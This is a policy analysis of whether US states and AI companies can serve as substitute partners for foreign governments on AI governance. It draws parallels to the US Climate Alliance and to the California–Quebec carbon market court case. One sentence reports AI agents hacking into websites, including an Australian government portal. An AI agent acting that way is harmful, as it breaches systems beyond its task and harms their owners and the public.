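# US states and companies as substitute partners for international AI governance

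## What foreign governments would need from an American partner

Most of the companies that train the most capable AI models are American, and since 2025 the US federal government has refused to join international rules for them. Foreign governments that want such rules, or at least warning of the dangers, can turn instead to individual states, above all California, or to the companies themselves. A state or company is a substitute partner when a foreign government deals with it because the federal government will not take part. There is a precedent in climate policy. After President Donald Trump announced in 2017 that the country would leave the Paris Agreement, a group of states pledged to keep working toward its goals.

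How well US states and companies can substitute for the federal government depends on what foreign governments wanted from it and how much of that it still offers.

### Why American participation matters

Computing power is a rough measure of how concentrated the field is. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises findings from a United Nations scientific panel that the United States accounts for about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China for about 15%, which leaves about 10% for all other countries. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all headquartered in California. State laws call such companies frontier developers and define them by the computing power they use in training and, for the heaviest duties, by their revenue.

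Foreign governments can set conditions on what a company sells in their territory. The European Union does this through its AI Act. Some of the act's transparency rules took effect on 2 August 2026, although the EU delayed its duties for high-risk systems by 16 months. But conditions on sales give governments little power over a model before it is sold. A model that a company in San Francisco is still training, or that only its own staff use, has not entered any foreign market, and officials in Brussels or Canberra cannot send inspectors to California to look at it. They know only what the company chooses to tell them and what an American authority passes on.

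AI systems can also harm a foreign country without being sold there. *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks online by themselves, hacked into several websites, including an Australian government portal. Other laboratories then reported similar incidents.

Washington can see more of what the laboratories are doing, but it too depends on their consent. An executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026 set up a framework under which developers can give the federal government up to 30 days' access to a model before release, but it disclaims any licence or approval requirement. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests advanced models, also has evaluation agreements with five companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Tanner and colleagues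 could not tell whether the order's access scheme would feed those tests or run separately from them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has confirmed that the reviews are voluntary but said the administration reserves the right to intervene if a laboratory proceeds despite safety concerns, as Brown reported in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (2026). Foreign governments would therefore be relying on a voluntary scheme and the possibility of federal intervention, rather than on binding federal rules for frontier models.

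### The federal position since 2025

In February 2025 about 60 signatories, including France, India, Japan and China, backed a statement on safe and trustworthy AI at a summit in Paris. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign, according to Tech.co's *US and UK Fail To Sign AI Safety Declaration*. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry, but he asked for regimes that would "foster the creation of AI technology rather than strangle it" and did not reject international arrangements altogether.

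The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* describes the domestic changes that followed. In March 2025 the federal standards agency told its partner scientists to drop "AI safety" from the skills it expected of them. In June the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute CAISI, with a new emphasis on American innovation. The government nevertheless remained in the international network of public bodies that test AI, alongside eight other countries and the EU. The network has since removed "safety" from its name.

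When the UN launched its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, told the UN that the US totally rejected attempts by international bodies at "centralized control and global governance of AI". Axios' *The world pushes ahead on AI safety* reports that no US official spoke at a side event that week on global "red lines" for AI.

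Trump took the same position fourteen months later, when he told leaders at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

By then, though, the administration's officials were taking part in more international meetings on AI. A White House adviser spoke at the UN dialogue in Geneva in July 2026, mostly about adoption and economic growth. Less than two weeks earlier, the State Department had hosted a summit of Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. There, the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement in favour of a pro-growth approach to AI. These efforts suggest that the administration wanted some part in AI diplomacy.

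### The notification proposal to China

The largest change concerned China. On 20 September 2026 Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and told reporters afterwards that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. He said the aim was to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers (Sedensky, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, 2026). The two sides left chip export controls out of the talks, and Beijing gave no immediate answer (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026).

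After Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington, both governments announced that they would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House called it a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese government called it an "AI Dialogue".

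What would pass through the channel is much less clear. On 3 October Axios quoted Bessent as planning to propose a notification process, a week after both governments had announced one. Axios may have recorded the interview earlier, or the two sides may have agreed on little beyond the channel's existence. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that by 10 November he was describing a direct line for alerts about serious incidents, and said he expected the two countries to compare how they test advanced models before release. A week later the public statements still did not specify who would staff the line or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out.

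Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November did not fill the gap. Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control, but the Chinese foreign ministry's account described no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump told NBC that he and Xi both favoured some minimum safeguards but had not discussed what the minimum was, if BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported the interview correctly. They were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

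Bessent's proposal therefore quickly produced an agreement in principle, but its operating details are not public. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, thought it might set a precedent for others, and it might. As announced, however, the line connects Washington and Beijing, and neither government's announcement entitles a third country such as Australia to a call.

Federal opposition is therefore narrower than the speeches suggest. Washington opposes international rules on what AI developers may build, and international bodies with the power to set them. It will bargain with a rival over incidents, lead coalitions of its own choosing and take part in technical work on measurement. It may well consider a foreign government's request for a common method of testing models, but a request for a treaty limit on training them has almost no chance of success under this administration.

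### The five functions

A foreign government wants an American partner to serve five functions. These are best considered separately, because a partner can be strong in one and useless in another.

- Binding rules on developers. The partner can order a company to do something and penalise it for refusing. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, obliges large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation.
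- Information about risks and incidents. After the intrusion into its portal, Australia would have wanted prompt notice and enough technical detail to check its other systems.
- Access to test models. A body such as the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, needs to examine a model while the developer can still change it. The 30-day window in Trump's order offers American agencies that kind of access.
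- Authority to make commitments. The partner must be able to deliver what it promises. Chip export controls are a plain case: Bessent could leave them out of the talks with China because they were his government's to offer. No governor or chief executive could have put them on the table.
- Commitments that last. A government that had built its plans around the US AI Safety Institute in 2024 was dealing, by June 2025, with a body that had a different name and a different mission.

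Governments will weigh these needs differently. A government worried that a model could help someone build a biological weapon will care most about access and early warning, and may accept a non-binding arrangement if it works. But restraining a race between developers takes rules and authority, so a cooperative AI lab is of little use to a government with that goal.

No state or company can match the federal government's authority, but even the federal government would not meet all of these needs. Companies give it access to their models voluntarily, its order disclaims any licensing requirement, and a later president can revoke that order. It makes little sense to fault a state or a company for not supplying what the federal government does not supply either.

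### Replacing Washington or adding to it

A substitute partner can do something the federal government does not do, or add to something it already does. SB 53 is an example of the first, since the federal order imposes no comparable duty on developers. A company that opens its models to a foreign institute is mostly doing the second, because CAISI already tests models from the main American developers and works with foreign counterparts through the international network. A second group of testers may well catch what the first one missed. But an arrangement that relies on federal tests or expertise becomes weaker if the federal government withdraws them, leaving the foreign government with only what the substitute partner can provide on its own.

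States and companies cannot fill some of the federal government's roles. If Beijing raised an alarm about an American model during a security crisis, for example, neither California nor OpenAI could respond on behalf of the United States.

The German Marshall Fund in effect recommends that Europeans work with US states in addition to the federal government. The venues it suggests include the international testing network, to which the federal government still belongs, and state offices in California and New York. It advises Europeans to present joint work as a matter of catastrophic risk, cybersecurity, privacy or children's safety, and to avoid the label "AI safety".

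AI companies already have some direct access to foreign leaders. At the G7 summit in June 2026, France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other firms to a working lunch with the leaders. But a company considering a promise to a foreign government also has to consider the US government as a customer. A national security memorandum that Trump signed the same month orders the government to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how it uses their products.

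### State power, preemption and memoranda

The US Constitution gives the federal government a list of powers, including defence, treaties and the regulation of commerce between states and with other countries, and leaves the rest to the states. A state can pass laws to protect its residents without permission from Washington, and it can regulate companies that do business within its borders. Both levels of government regulate much of the economy. An AI developer in San Francisco, for example, is subject to both California and federal law, so a foreign government could in principle find a regulator at either level.

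Valid federal law displaces state law that conflicts with it, which is known as preemption. Suppose a state requires developers to report serious incidents to its own emergency office, and Congress then passes a statute under which only a federal agency may collect such reports. The state's requirement would no longer apply, even if it was working well, and any foreign government that relied on those reports would lose them too.

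Congress can preempt state law, and so can a federal agency using power that Congress has given it. A president cannot do so by executive order alone, which is why many legal experts expected court challenges to the order targeting state AI laws that Trump issued in December 2025.

States have far less freedom in foreign relations. The Constitution forbids them to make treaties, and its Compact Clause requires Congress to consent to their agreements with foreign powers. States that want to work with another country therefore tend to sign a memorandum of understanding (MOU), a written statement of intended cooperation that usually has no legal force. National governments also use MOUs, and at the September 2026 summit China and the United States agreed to sign one on crisis communications between their armed forces. An MOU can name contact people, list subjects for joint work and commit both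 sides to regular meetings, but if one side stops responding, the other usually can't enforce it in court.

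## The US Climate Alliance after the 2017 Paris withdrawal

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country chooses its own target for cutting greenhouse gas emissions and is expected to set a stronger one every five years. A country that misses its target faces no penalty. President Barack Obama had promised that the United States would cut its emissions by 26–28% from 2005 levels by 2025. On 1 June 2017, the day Trump announced that the country would withdraw, the governors of California, New York and Washington said their states would pursue Obama's target anyway. They called their group the United States Climate Alliance.

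The governors also promised to meet or exceed the targets of the Clean Power Plan, according to the Governor of Washington's *United States Climate Alliance adds 10 new members to coalition*. The plan, a federal limit on carbon dioxide from power stations, had never taken effect because the Supreme Court suspended it in 2016. The governors were therefore adopting its targets voluntarily, along with the Paris commitment that Trump was abandoning.

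### Members and their promises

Governing, a magazine about state and local government, reported the founders' estimate that their states had more than 20% of the US population and at least 10% of its emissions. Nine more states and Puerto Rico joined within days. The Alliance soon had 13 states and one territory, with 32.3% of the US population and 37.7% of the economy, according to EESI, a policy institute in Washington. Another eight states joined in 2019, several of them under newly elected Democratic governors.

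In September 2026 the Alliance had 24 governors, who represented about 55% of the US population and 60% of the economy, according to the Governor of Washington's *U.S. Governors and Mayors Supercharge State-City Climate Collaboration at Climate Week NYC* (2026). Those shares have barely changed since the U.S. Climate Alliance's *2023 Annual Report* (2023), which gave 55% and 59%. Member states produce a much smaller share of national emissions, about 40%. The states that produce the rest include those where cutting a ton of carbon dioxide often costs the least.

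Governors hold the membership, so a new governor has to renew it. New Jersey had been in the Alliance since 2018, but its new governor, Mikie Sherrill, had to join in March 2026 to keep the state in (U.S. Climate Alliance, 2026). Montana dropped out in 2021 because its new Republican governor, Greg Gianforte, did not answer the invitation to stay (Montana Public Radio, 2021). Virginia, Nevada and Louisiana also left after Republican governors replaced Democrats. Virginia rejoined in April 2026 under a Democrat, Abigail Spanberger (Governor of Virginia, *Governor Spanberger Joins Bipartisan Climate Alliance on Earth Day*, 2026). The Alliance calls itself bipartisan, and three Republican governors joined in its first year, but Phil Scott of Vermont is the only one left.

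A foreign government that relies on the Alliance thus depends on some two dozen separate elections. This is less fragile than it sounds, because an election in one state, such as Montana, can remove only that state, whereas a presidential election can withdraw the whole country.

The members have expanded their promises since 2017. They now aim to cut their net emissions by 50–52% by 2030 and 61–66% by 2035, both from 2005 levels, and to reach net zero by 2050. They also promise to speed up climate policy, pay attention to fairness as they do so, and report their progress to other countries. They took the 2035 target from the national one that the Biden administration set shortly before leaving office (U.S. Climate Alliance, *Pressing Forward*, 2025). All the targets are collective, so no one can show that an individual governor has missed one. The Alliance has no power to make rules, so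 any legal force its promises have comes from each state's own laws, such as renewable energy standards and carbon markets.

### Cities and companies

In June 2017, mayors, companies and universities made a parallel promise in an open letter, "We Are Still In". They vowed to keep supporting the Paris Agreement "in the absence of leadership from Washington", as quoted in DW's *US states form Climate Alliance, vow to uphold Paris*.

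It was hard to tell what a signature committed anyone to. Scientific American reported that when Boston's mayor, Marty Walsh, tweeted that he had signed, one person replied that Walsh had no idea what he was committing to, and another hoped he had concrete plans. Some mayors did have a plan. A group called Climate Mayors had asked carmakers how many electric vehicles they could supply, how soon and at what price, and offered a very large joint order.

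Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York, and Jerry Brown, then governor of California, set up America's Pledge to calculate the combined effect of these promises. In 2019 it reported that the coalitions supporting the Paris Agreement represented 65% of the US population, 68% of the economy and 51% of emissions. America Is All In, which also includes states and tribal nations, later replaced We Are Still In.

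The cities add some geographical reach. Climate Mayors now has more than 350 members in 47 states, including many states whose governors have not joined the Alliance. The two groups announced a formal partnership in September 2026. But mayors have less legal power than governors, and a state legislature can usually take away a mayor's powers.

### At the UN talks

Countries that have joined the UN climate treaties meet each year at a Conference of the Parties (COP). States and cities can attend as observers and have a recognised group, the Local Governments and Municipal Authorities constituency, which represents subnational governments worldwide. Observers can hold events, lobby and sometimes address the meeting, but they cannot vote or submit a national pledge. Since the parties in practice decide by consensus, the larger handicap may be that a US state cannot block a decision or trade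 concessions. The Governor of California's *Munich Security Conference* (2026) concedes that joining the Paris Agreement takes federal action.

This mattered less than one might expect during the first withdrawal, because the agreement's rules delayed the American exit until November 2020 and President Joe Biden rejoined a few months later. In autumn 2017, the Governor of Washington announced that the Alliance planned to present its first progress report at COP23 in Germany. The United States was still a party and still sent negotiators, so the governors were adding to an official American presence.

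COP30, held in Brazil in November 2025, was the first COP since the series began in 1995 without official US representation, according to Good Morning America. State and local leaders therefore had no official delegation to supplement. More than 100 of them went to Brazil, as announced in the U.S. Climate Alliance's *Governors Evers and Lujan Grisham, Mayor Gallego, and Gina McCarthy* (2025). The programme published by America Is All In shows that many of the events were in Rio de Janeiro, at a forum for local leaders and a summit of mayors, while the negotiations took place in Belém. In Belém, the group hosted local leaders in a pavilion run by a business coalition.

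The American contingent was larger at COP31 in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026. Moorhead (2026), in *COP31*, counted more than 120 elected officials behind the effort, and about 18 Democratic members of Congress attended, according to Luby (2026), in *U.S. Democrats Attend COP31*. Governor Gavin Newsom of California met Brazil's president and signed a partnership with Portugal, according to the Governor of California's *As Trump abandons America’s allies, Governor Newsom rallies world leaders* (2026). The Turkish hosts had also formally partnered with Bloomberg Philanthropies, Michael Bloomberg's foundation, to support the conference's programme of voluntary action.

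Foreign delegates welcomed the American visitors but did not see them as a substitute for the US government. Volcovici (2026), in *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31*, quotes Jess Gasper Jr., the environment minister of the Marshall Islands, as saying, "We look to the US for leadership." He added that state and local decisions could make a major difference. Yaw Bediako Osafo, a Ghanaian who leads a group of African negotiators, recalled that everyone used to listen when America spoke. Gelles and Friedman (2026), in *The U.S. Quit Global Climate Talks*, add that Washington has stopped paying to help vulnerable countries cope with climate change. For Ghana or the Marshall Islands, that money may matter more than anything a governor could say in Antalya, and the Alliance has no budget for such aid.

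Regional politicians from Europe have a better position than American governors, who had no national delegation to join. The European Committee of the Regions arranged to attend COP31 as part of the EU's delegation, which brings its members closer to the negotiations.

In October 2026, the UN's annual Emissions Gap Report estimated that the world would warm by 2.6°C this century if other countries kept their pledges, 0.3°C more than a comparable estimate a year earlier. *U.S. Is an Outlier Among Rich Nations in Slowing Climate Progress* (Harlan, 2026) attributes the increase partly to the United States abandoning its pledge. The estimate rose even though the Alliance had adopted the same percentages as the national pledge for its own members.

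Outside the UN process, foreign governments have been willing to deal with states directly. The EU's climate commissioner, Wopke Hoekstra, appeared with California's Governor Newsom at an America Is All In event in September 2026, the same week that California signed a memorandum with Spain on clean energy, carbon markets and methane, as *Newsom Signs Clean Energy Pact With Spain at Climate Week NYC* (2026) reports. According to the governor, advice from the state's air regulator under a 2023 memorandum helped Australia write its first vehicle emissions standards.

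The federal government's attitude to such contacts has changed with each administration. Biden signed a law on state and city diplomacy in 2022 and created a State Department office for it, but the office did not last into Trump's second term. When California signed a memorandum with the United Kingdom in February 2026, Trump said it was "inappropriate" for the British to be dealing with Newsom, according to Corporate Knights' *U.S. states and cities are building a parallel system for climate diplomacy*. The article also describes a proposal by Jakob Wiedekind, a political scientist at the University of North Carolina, for a standing transatlantic framework for states and regions. It would be kept separate from the COPs, which he considers too politicised, and would work on subjects that Republican legislators might support, such as wildfires and flooding.

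### What happened to emissions

The Alliance publishes its members' emissions each year, using calculations by the research firm Rhodium Group based on federal data. The U.S. Climate Alliance (2025) reported that members cut their net emissions by 24% between 2005 and 2023, compared with 16% for other states and territories and 19% for the country as a whole. The members' economies grew by 34% over the same period. At that point the Alliance considered itself within the margin of error of its 2025 target, a 26% cut.

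Most of the progress came from electricity, where the members' emissions fell by 45%. Their transport emissions fell by 17% while those in the rest of the country stayed flat. Emissions from commercial buildings barely changed.

These figures are good evidence that member states are decarbonising faster than the others, but weak evidence that the Alliance is the reason. Twelve of the eighteen years covered had passed before it existed, and most of the states that joined already had climate policies. The gap is also smaller in national terms than it first appears. Members produce about 40% of US emissions, so their eight extra percentage points of reductions equal roughly 3% of the country's 2005 emissions.

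The comparison might also understate what the states achieved. If California's rules create a market for electric cars or batteries and prices fall, Texans buy them too, and the resulting emissions cuts are credited to non-members.

### State policy, markets and federal rules

Renewable electricity offers a rough way to separate the causes. US renewable generation grew by 740 terawatt-hours between 2000 and 2024, of which state policies required only 300, according to the Alliance's 2025 annual report. State mandates therefore account for at most about 40% of the growth. Some of the required 300 terawatt-hours would probably have been added without mandates, because wind and solar became cheap. The Alliance attributes the growth to market forces, but that market included federal tax credits for wind and solar power.

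In 2005, federal forecasters expected carbon dioxide emissions from energy to rise by 21% by 2021. Emissions in 2021 were almost 36% below that forecast. The Alliance credits technology, markets, and state and federal government for the difference, but doesn't estimate how much each contributed.

The US Climate Alliance commissioned the firm E3 to model its members' emissions across the whole economy under three scenarios, which partly separate the effects of state and federal policy. All three assume that existing state policies stay in place. The first keeps the federal policies in force in January 2025. The second removes the main federal policies that the Trump administration has targeted, including those that a lawsuit might save. The third also removes those federal policies but assumes that the members jointly adopt further policies, each of which at least one member already has or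 is considering.

| Alliance members' emissions, compared with 2005 | 2030 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| State policies and January 2025 federal policies | −39% | −48% |
| State policies after federal rollbacks | −34% | −39% |
| Rollbacks, plus further joint action by members | – | about −51% |
| The Alliance's targets | −50 to −52% | −61 to −66% |

E3 estimated that joint action would bring 2035 emissions to 20% below the rollback scenario, which works out to about 51% below 2005 levels. If all the states did what the most ambitious among them are doing, they could therefore slightly more than offset the reductions they expect to lose from federal policy. They would still miss their own target by at least ten percentage points. The model isolates the federal contribution, which is nine percentage points by 2035, but it cannot isolate the effect of existing state policies because every scenario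 includes them.

*Fusing subnational with national climate action is central to decarbonization*, a peer-reviewed study by Hultman, Clarke and colleagues, tried to estimate how much states, cities and companies could reduce national emissions. The team entered their commitments into an integrated assessment model, which simulates how the energy system, the wider economy and the climate interact. Using a single model helps account for overlap between commitments. If California, San Francisco and a company based there all promise clean electricity, adding up their promises would count the same ton of emissions cuts three times.

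The University of Maryland's *New analysis finds subnational action critical to global approaches to climate change* estimates that existing commitments could bring US emissions to 25% below 2005 levels by 2030. That would have put the country just short of Obama's target, five years late. The figure assumes that everyone keeps their promises, and because it starts from 2005, it includes cuts made before any of the coalitions existed. More ambitious action by the same states, cities and companies would reduce emissions further, but a cut of up to 49% would also require expanded national policy. The study is not a fully independent check on the coalitions, since America's Pledge had published the same 25% estimate in 2019.

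E3 ran no comparable scenario. Its joint-action case assumes that the federal rollbacks stay in place, so it does not show whether state and federal policy together would reach the Alliance's targets.

### The second withdrawal

Trump announced a second withdrawal from the Paris Agreement on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The Alliance told the head of the UN climate secretariat in a letter that its governors would carry on. The administration has since announced that it will also leave the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the 1992 treaty on which the Paris Agreement rests. A future president would then have to bring the country back into both.

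During Trump's first term, the White House had already sued to end the link between California's carbon market and Quebec's, as Corporate Knights recounts. In his second term, the federal government took further measures against state climate policy and cut federal policies that the states had relied on. A 2025 executive order targeted state climate laws, much as Trump's order that December targeted state AI laws. Washington also revoked its approval of California's rule that would have ended sales of new petrol cars by model year 2035. California sued immediately, according to Fargo (2026). Congress brought an early end to tax credits for clean energy, which Dawn's *US state leaders take stage at UN climate summit* (2025) says could cripple the renewables industry. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) repealed its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, the legal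 basis for federal limits on them. In April 2026, health and environmental groups asked the EPA to reconsider the repeal, as the Environmental Defense Fund's *Rejoining RGGI is a Huge Win for Virginia Climate and Communities* notes.

The states have fought back with some success. Their attorneys general went to court and recovered federal money for climate and energy programmes. Eleven governors started a coalition to defend their authority over vehicle pollution, and it soon grew to 13 states. Segall, a legal scholar, sees another defence in the contracts some carmakers had signed with a state to reduce vehicle emissions, because a contract does not lapse when the federal rule behind it does. He argues that state programmes are harder to reverse than a single national one, because an opponent has to defeat them one at a time.

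The United States was nevertheless the only major economy where emissions rose sharply in 2025, according to NPR's *United Nations report highlights significant increase in US climate pollution* (2026). Harlan attributes the rise partly to a cold winter and partly to electricity demand from new AI data centres, so it would be unfair to blame the governors for it, or to blame Trump for all of it. In 2026 emissions from power stations were on course to fall again as the stations burned less coal, despite federal efforts to keep coal plants open, according to Canary Media's *Power sector emissions set to fall in US amid lower coal use*.

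After the Democrats won the November 2026 congressional elections, the visitors in Antalya promised that the United States would return to the Paris Agreement "with humility". Foreign governments have seen the country leave, return and leave again within a decade, and may wonder how long another return would last.

### Why states could act on climate alone

The Alliance has achieved less than its members claim, but it has kept states that make up a large part of the American economy working towards an international target without the federal government. Four features of climate policy made this possible, and AI policy only partly shares them.

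States already had authority over much of what needed to change, including electricity companies, building codes and transport planning. In the spring of 2026, for example, Virginia's Governor Spanberger approved a regulation that returned the state to the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI), a market in which power stations in 11 states must hold an allowance for every ton of carbon dioxide they emit. Virginia's power stations had to comply from 1 July, with a budget of 11.48 million allowances for the rest of the year (RGGI, 2026). The state did not need federal approval for this. California does need federal approval to set its own vehicle standards, and the administration attacked that approval. State AI laws do not depend on an approval that Washington could revoke, but they are much newer, and the courts have had little chance to decide how far they can go.

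Emissions are also easy to measure, because analysts can estimate them from the fuel a state burns without relying on self-reporting. This helped when the federal government stopped being a dependable source. The Environmental Defense Fund had to file a freedom of information request to get the EPA's figures for 2023. Researchers at the University of Maryland then built a replacement inventory using the EPA's method, and Rhodium now uses it for 2005 to 2024, according to Rhodium Group's *Taking Stock 2026 Technical Appendix* (2026). Outsiders could not rebuild an AI model's safety record this way, because there is no agreed unit of danger and most of the evidence is on the developer's computers.

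Cutting emissions helps even if nobody else does it. If California emits a ton less, the atmosphere contains a ton less, apart from any emissions that move elsewhere with production. Reducing some AI risks depends more on what others do. A state might stop one company from releasing a model that helps people make biological weapons, but most of the protection is lost if a competitor elsewhere releases an equivalent one. Information is closer to the climate case, because a report of a serious incident in California is useful to officials in Canberra even if no other state requires one.

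Finally, the governors could follow an existing treaty. The Paris Agreement gave them a national target to copy, a reporting system and an annual meeting at which to present results, so a governor who wanted to uphold it in June 2017 did not have to negotiate anything. AI has no equivalent treaty with an American target. Even for climate this advantage is shrinking, because the Alliance took its 2035 goal from a pledge that the federal government has since abandoned. The next national pledges are due around 2030, and if the United States is still outside the agreement then, the governors will have to set their own target.

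## The California–Quebec carbon market and the limits on state agreements

The carbon markets of California and Quebec have been linked since January 2014, so a company in California can meet its obligations under state law with an emission permit issued by Quebec. This is more concrete than the promises of the Climate Alliance governors, which were made to the world in general and gave no foreign government anything it could use. The Trump administration sued in 2019 to end the link, and lost. The case is the best available guide to what a state may agree to with a foreign government without the federal government's consent, although only a federal trial court decided it.

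### One market under two laws

California and Quebec each run a cap-and-trade program, which requires companies to hold allowances for their emissions, much as the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative does for power stations. California's air regulator, the Air Resources Board, sets a yearly limit on the companies' combined greenhouse gas emissions, lowers it over time and issues allowances up to that limit. Companies receive some allowances directly and buy others at auction or from each other. Those that cut their emissions can sell or save their spare allowances.

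Quebec adopted its program in December 2011, two months after California. The two governments kept separate laws. Quebec aimed for deeper cuts by 2020, covered some gases that California left out and distributed its allowances differently, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California in *The United States of America v. The State of California* (2020). But each government accepts the other's allowances. If a cement plant in California emits 1,000 tons more than its allowances cover, it can buy 1,000 allowances from Quebec and surrender them to the Californian regulator. California's emissions may then exceed the state's limit by 1,000 tons, but companies in Quebec have 1,000 fewer allowances to use, so the combined limit still holds.

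The governments also auction their allowances jointly. A non-profit company, WCI, Inc., runs the auctions and tracks the allowances, but it cannot set policy or enforce anything. The first 21 joint auctions raised about $12 billion for California.

Before California links with a partner's program, the governor must find that the program is at least as strict as California's, that California can still enforce its own climate laws as fully as the law allows, that the link provides for enforcement, and that it exposes the state to no significant liability (California Air Resources Board, *California and Quebec sign agreement with Washington*). If the partner later stops meeting these requirements, California's regulator can end the link.

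Washington State is trying to join. *Washington, California and Québec move to link carbon markets* (von Kaenel, 2026) reports that the state signed an agreement with California and Quebec in June 2026, and that the three hope to link their markets in 2027. Companies in all three places would then bid in the same auctions and pay the same price, according to ICAP, a partnership of governments with carbon markets. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) described the draft agreement as non-binding, and each government still has to authorise the link under its own law.

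### Why the link is more than a statement of intent

California has also signed a climate declaration with New Zealand and Quebec. The California Air Resources Board's *Joint Declaration on Cooperation in the Fight Against Climate Change* commits the three governments to "explore opportunities" for aligning their carbon markets through discussions and shared information. No company would have to do anything differently if those discussions never took place. The link with Quebec, by contrast, determines whether a company has complied with the law, and people have paid billions of dollars for allowances expecting the link to continue.

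Little of this legal force comes from the agreement between the two governments. Under the current version, the California Air Resources Board's *Agreement on the Harmonization and Integration of Cap-and-Trade Programs* (2017), the two governments agree to consult each other, announce changes in advance and keep the information they exchange confidential. The agreement changes no statute, and each government keeps the right to amend or repeal its own program. By 2020 California had amended its rules more than five times without consulting Quebec. Quebec allowances are valid in California because of a California regulation. A foreign government that wants a similar arrangement for AI should therefore care more about whether the state writes the promise into its own rules than about the wording of a memorandum.

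Ontario's brief membership shows how easily a partner can leave. The province joined the market in January 2018. In June its incoming premier, Doug Ford, announced that it would withdraw, and two weeks later his cabinet revoked the program. Ontario gave California and Quebec no notice, although each party had agreed to try to give 12 months. California continued to accept the allowances that Ontario had already issued, which protected the companies that held them. California and Quebec have kept their market running through three changes of US president, and Ontario is the only member to have left so far.

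### Treaty or compact?

The federal government filed its suit in October 2019, about two weeks before it gave formal notice that it was leaving the Paris Agreement. It claimed California's agreement with Quebec was a treaty or, failing that, a compact that Congress had not approved. It also claimed the link between the two carbon markets intruded on the federal conduct of foreign affairs. It later dropped a fourth claim, about foreign commerce. The court ruled for California on the Treaty Clause and the Compact Clause in March 2020, and on foreign affairs that July.

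The Treaty Clause forbids a state to enter into "any Treaty, Alliance, or Confederation" and makes no exception for agreements that Congress approves. The Constitution doesn't define these words. In Virginia v. Tennessee (1893), a case about a state boundary, the Supreme Court borrowed an explanation from the jurist Joseph Story. Story described treaties as agreements of a political character, such as military alliances, arrangements for shared government, transfers of sovereignty and grants of general trading privileges. The district court decided that the agreement with Quebec fell well outside these categories. Each government kept its own program, and trade in one kind of permit was far narrower than a commercial treaty.

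Federal lawyers relied on a remark in Massachusetts v. EPA (2007), where the Supreme Court said that Massachusetts could not negotiate an emissions treaty with China or India. The district court could not tell what the Supreme Court had meant, and it treated the remark as a passing comment because nobody in the 2007 case had raised the Treaty Clause.

The Compact Clause was the harder question because its wording makes no exception for minor agreements. But the clause also covers agreements between US states, and the Supreme Court has not read it literally for those. Under Virginia v. Tennessee, such an agreement needs Congress's consent only if it tends to increase the states' political power in a way that may encroach on federal supremacy. In U.S. Steel v. Multistate Tax Commission (1978), the Court applied this test by asking whether the agreement lets a state do anything it could not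 do alone, whether it hands sovereign power to an outside body, and whether each state can leave when it likes.

Northeast Bancorp (1985) added some typical signs of a compact, including a joint regulatory body, rules that depend on reciprocal action, and a ban on any party changing or ending the arrangement on its own.

The California–Quebec agreement passed all these tests. California already had the power to regulate pollution, WCI had no regulatory authority, and California's program could operate without Quebec's. The most awkward provision for California required the parties' unanimous written consent to terminate the agreement. The court did not find it decisive, because California could still repeal the regulations that gave the link its effect, and Ontario had left without anyone's permission. Federal lawyers argued that California had too much money at stake to leave. The court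 accepted that leaving might be costly but held that the relevant question was whether California was legally free to leave.

All of this assumes that the lenient test for agreements between states also applies to agreements with foreign governments, which the Supreme Court has never confirmed. In Holmes v. Jennison (1840), however, four justices thought that the governor of Vermont needed the consent of Congress for an arrangement like the one he had ordered, which was to hand a murder suspect over to the Canadian authorities. The district court used the lenient test because other courts had done so and the State Department had endorsed it. Most experts agree with that choice, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *California's Cap-and-Trade Agreement with Quebec*, which warns that hundreds of other agreements would be in doubt if the Supreme Court struck down the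 one with Quebec.

Curtis Bradley, a legal scholar at the University of Chicago, calls the court's conclusions debatable in *State International Agreements*, because the agreement is formal and ongoing, deals with national policy and uses mandatory language throughout. He thinks the ruling largely replaces a rule that Congress must approve state agreements with a rule that states may make them unless Congress objects. That seems a fair reading, because the ruling lets states avoid the Compact Clause simply by putting the binding part of an agreement in their own regulations and keeping the right to repeal it.

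### When state action intrudes on foreign policy

A state measure that satisfies both clauses can still be invalid under foreign affairs preemption, which has two branches. The first invalidates a state measure that conflicts with an express federal foreign policy. The second may invalidate a measure even without such a conflict, if it enters the field of foreign affairs and does not address a traditional state responsibility. Three Supreme Court cases set most of the doctrine's boundaries.

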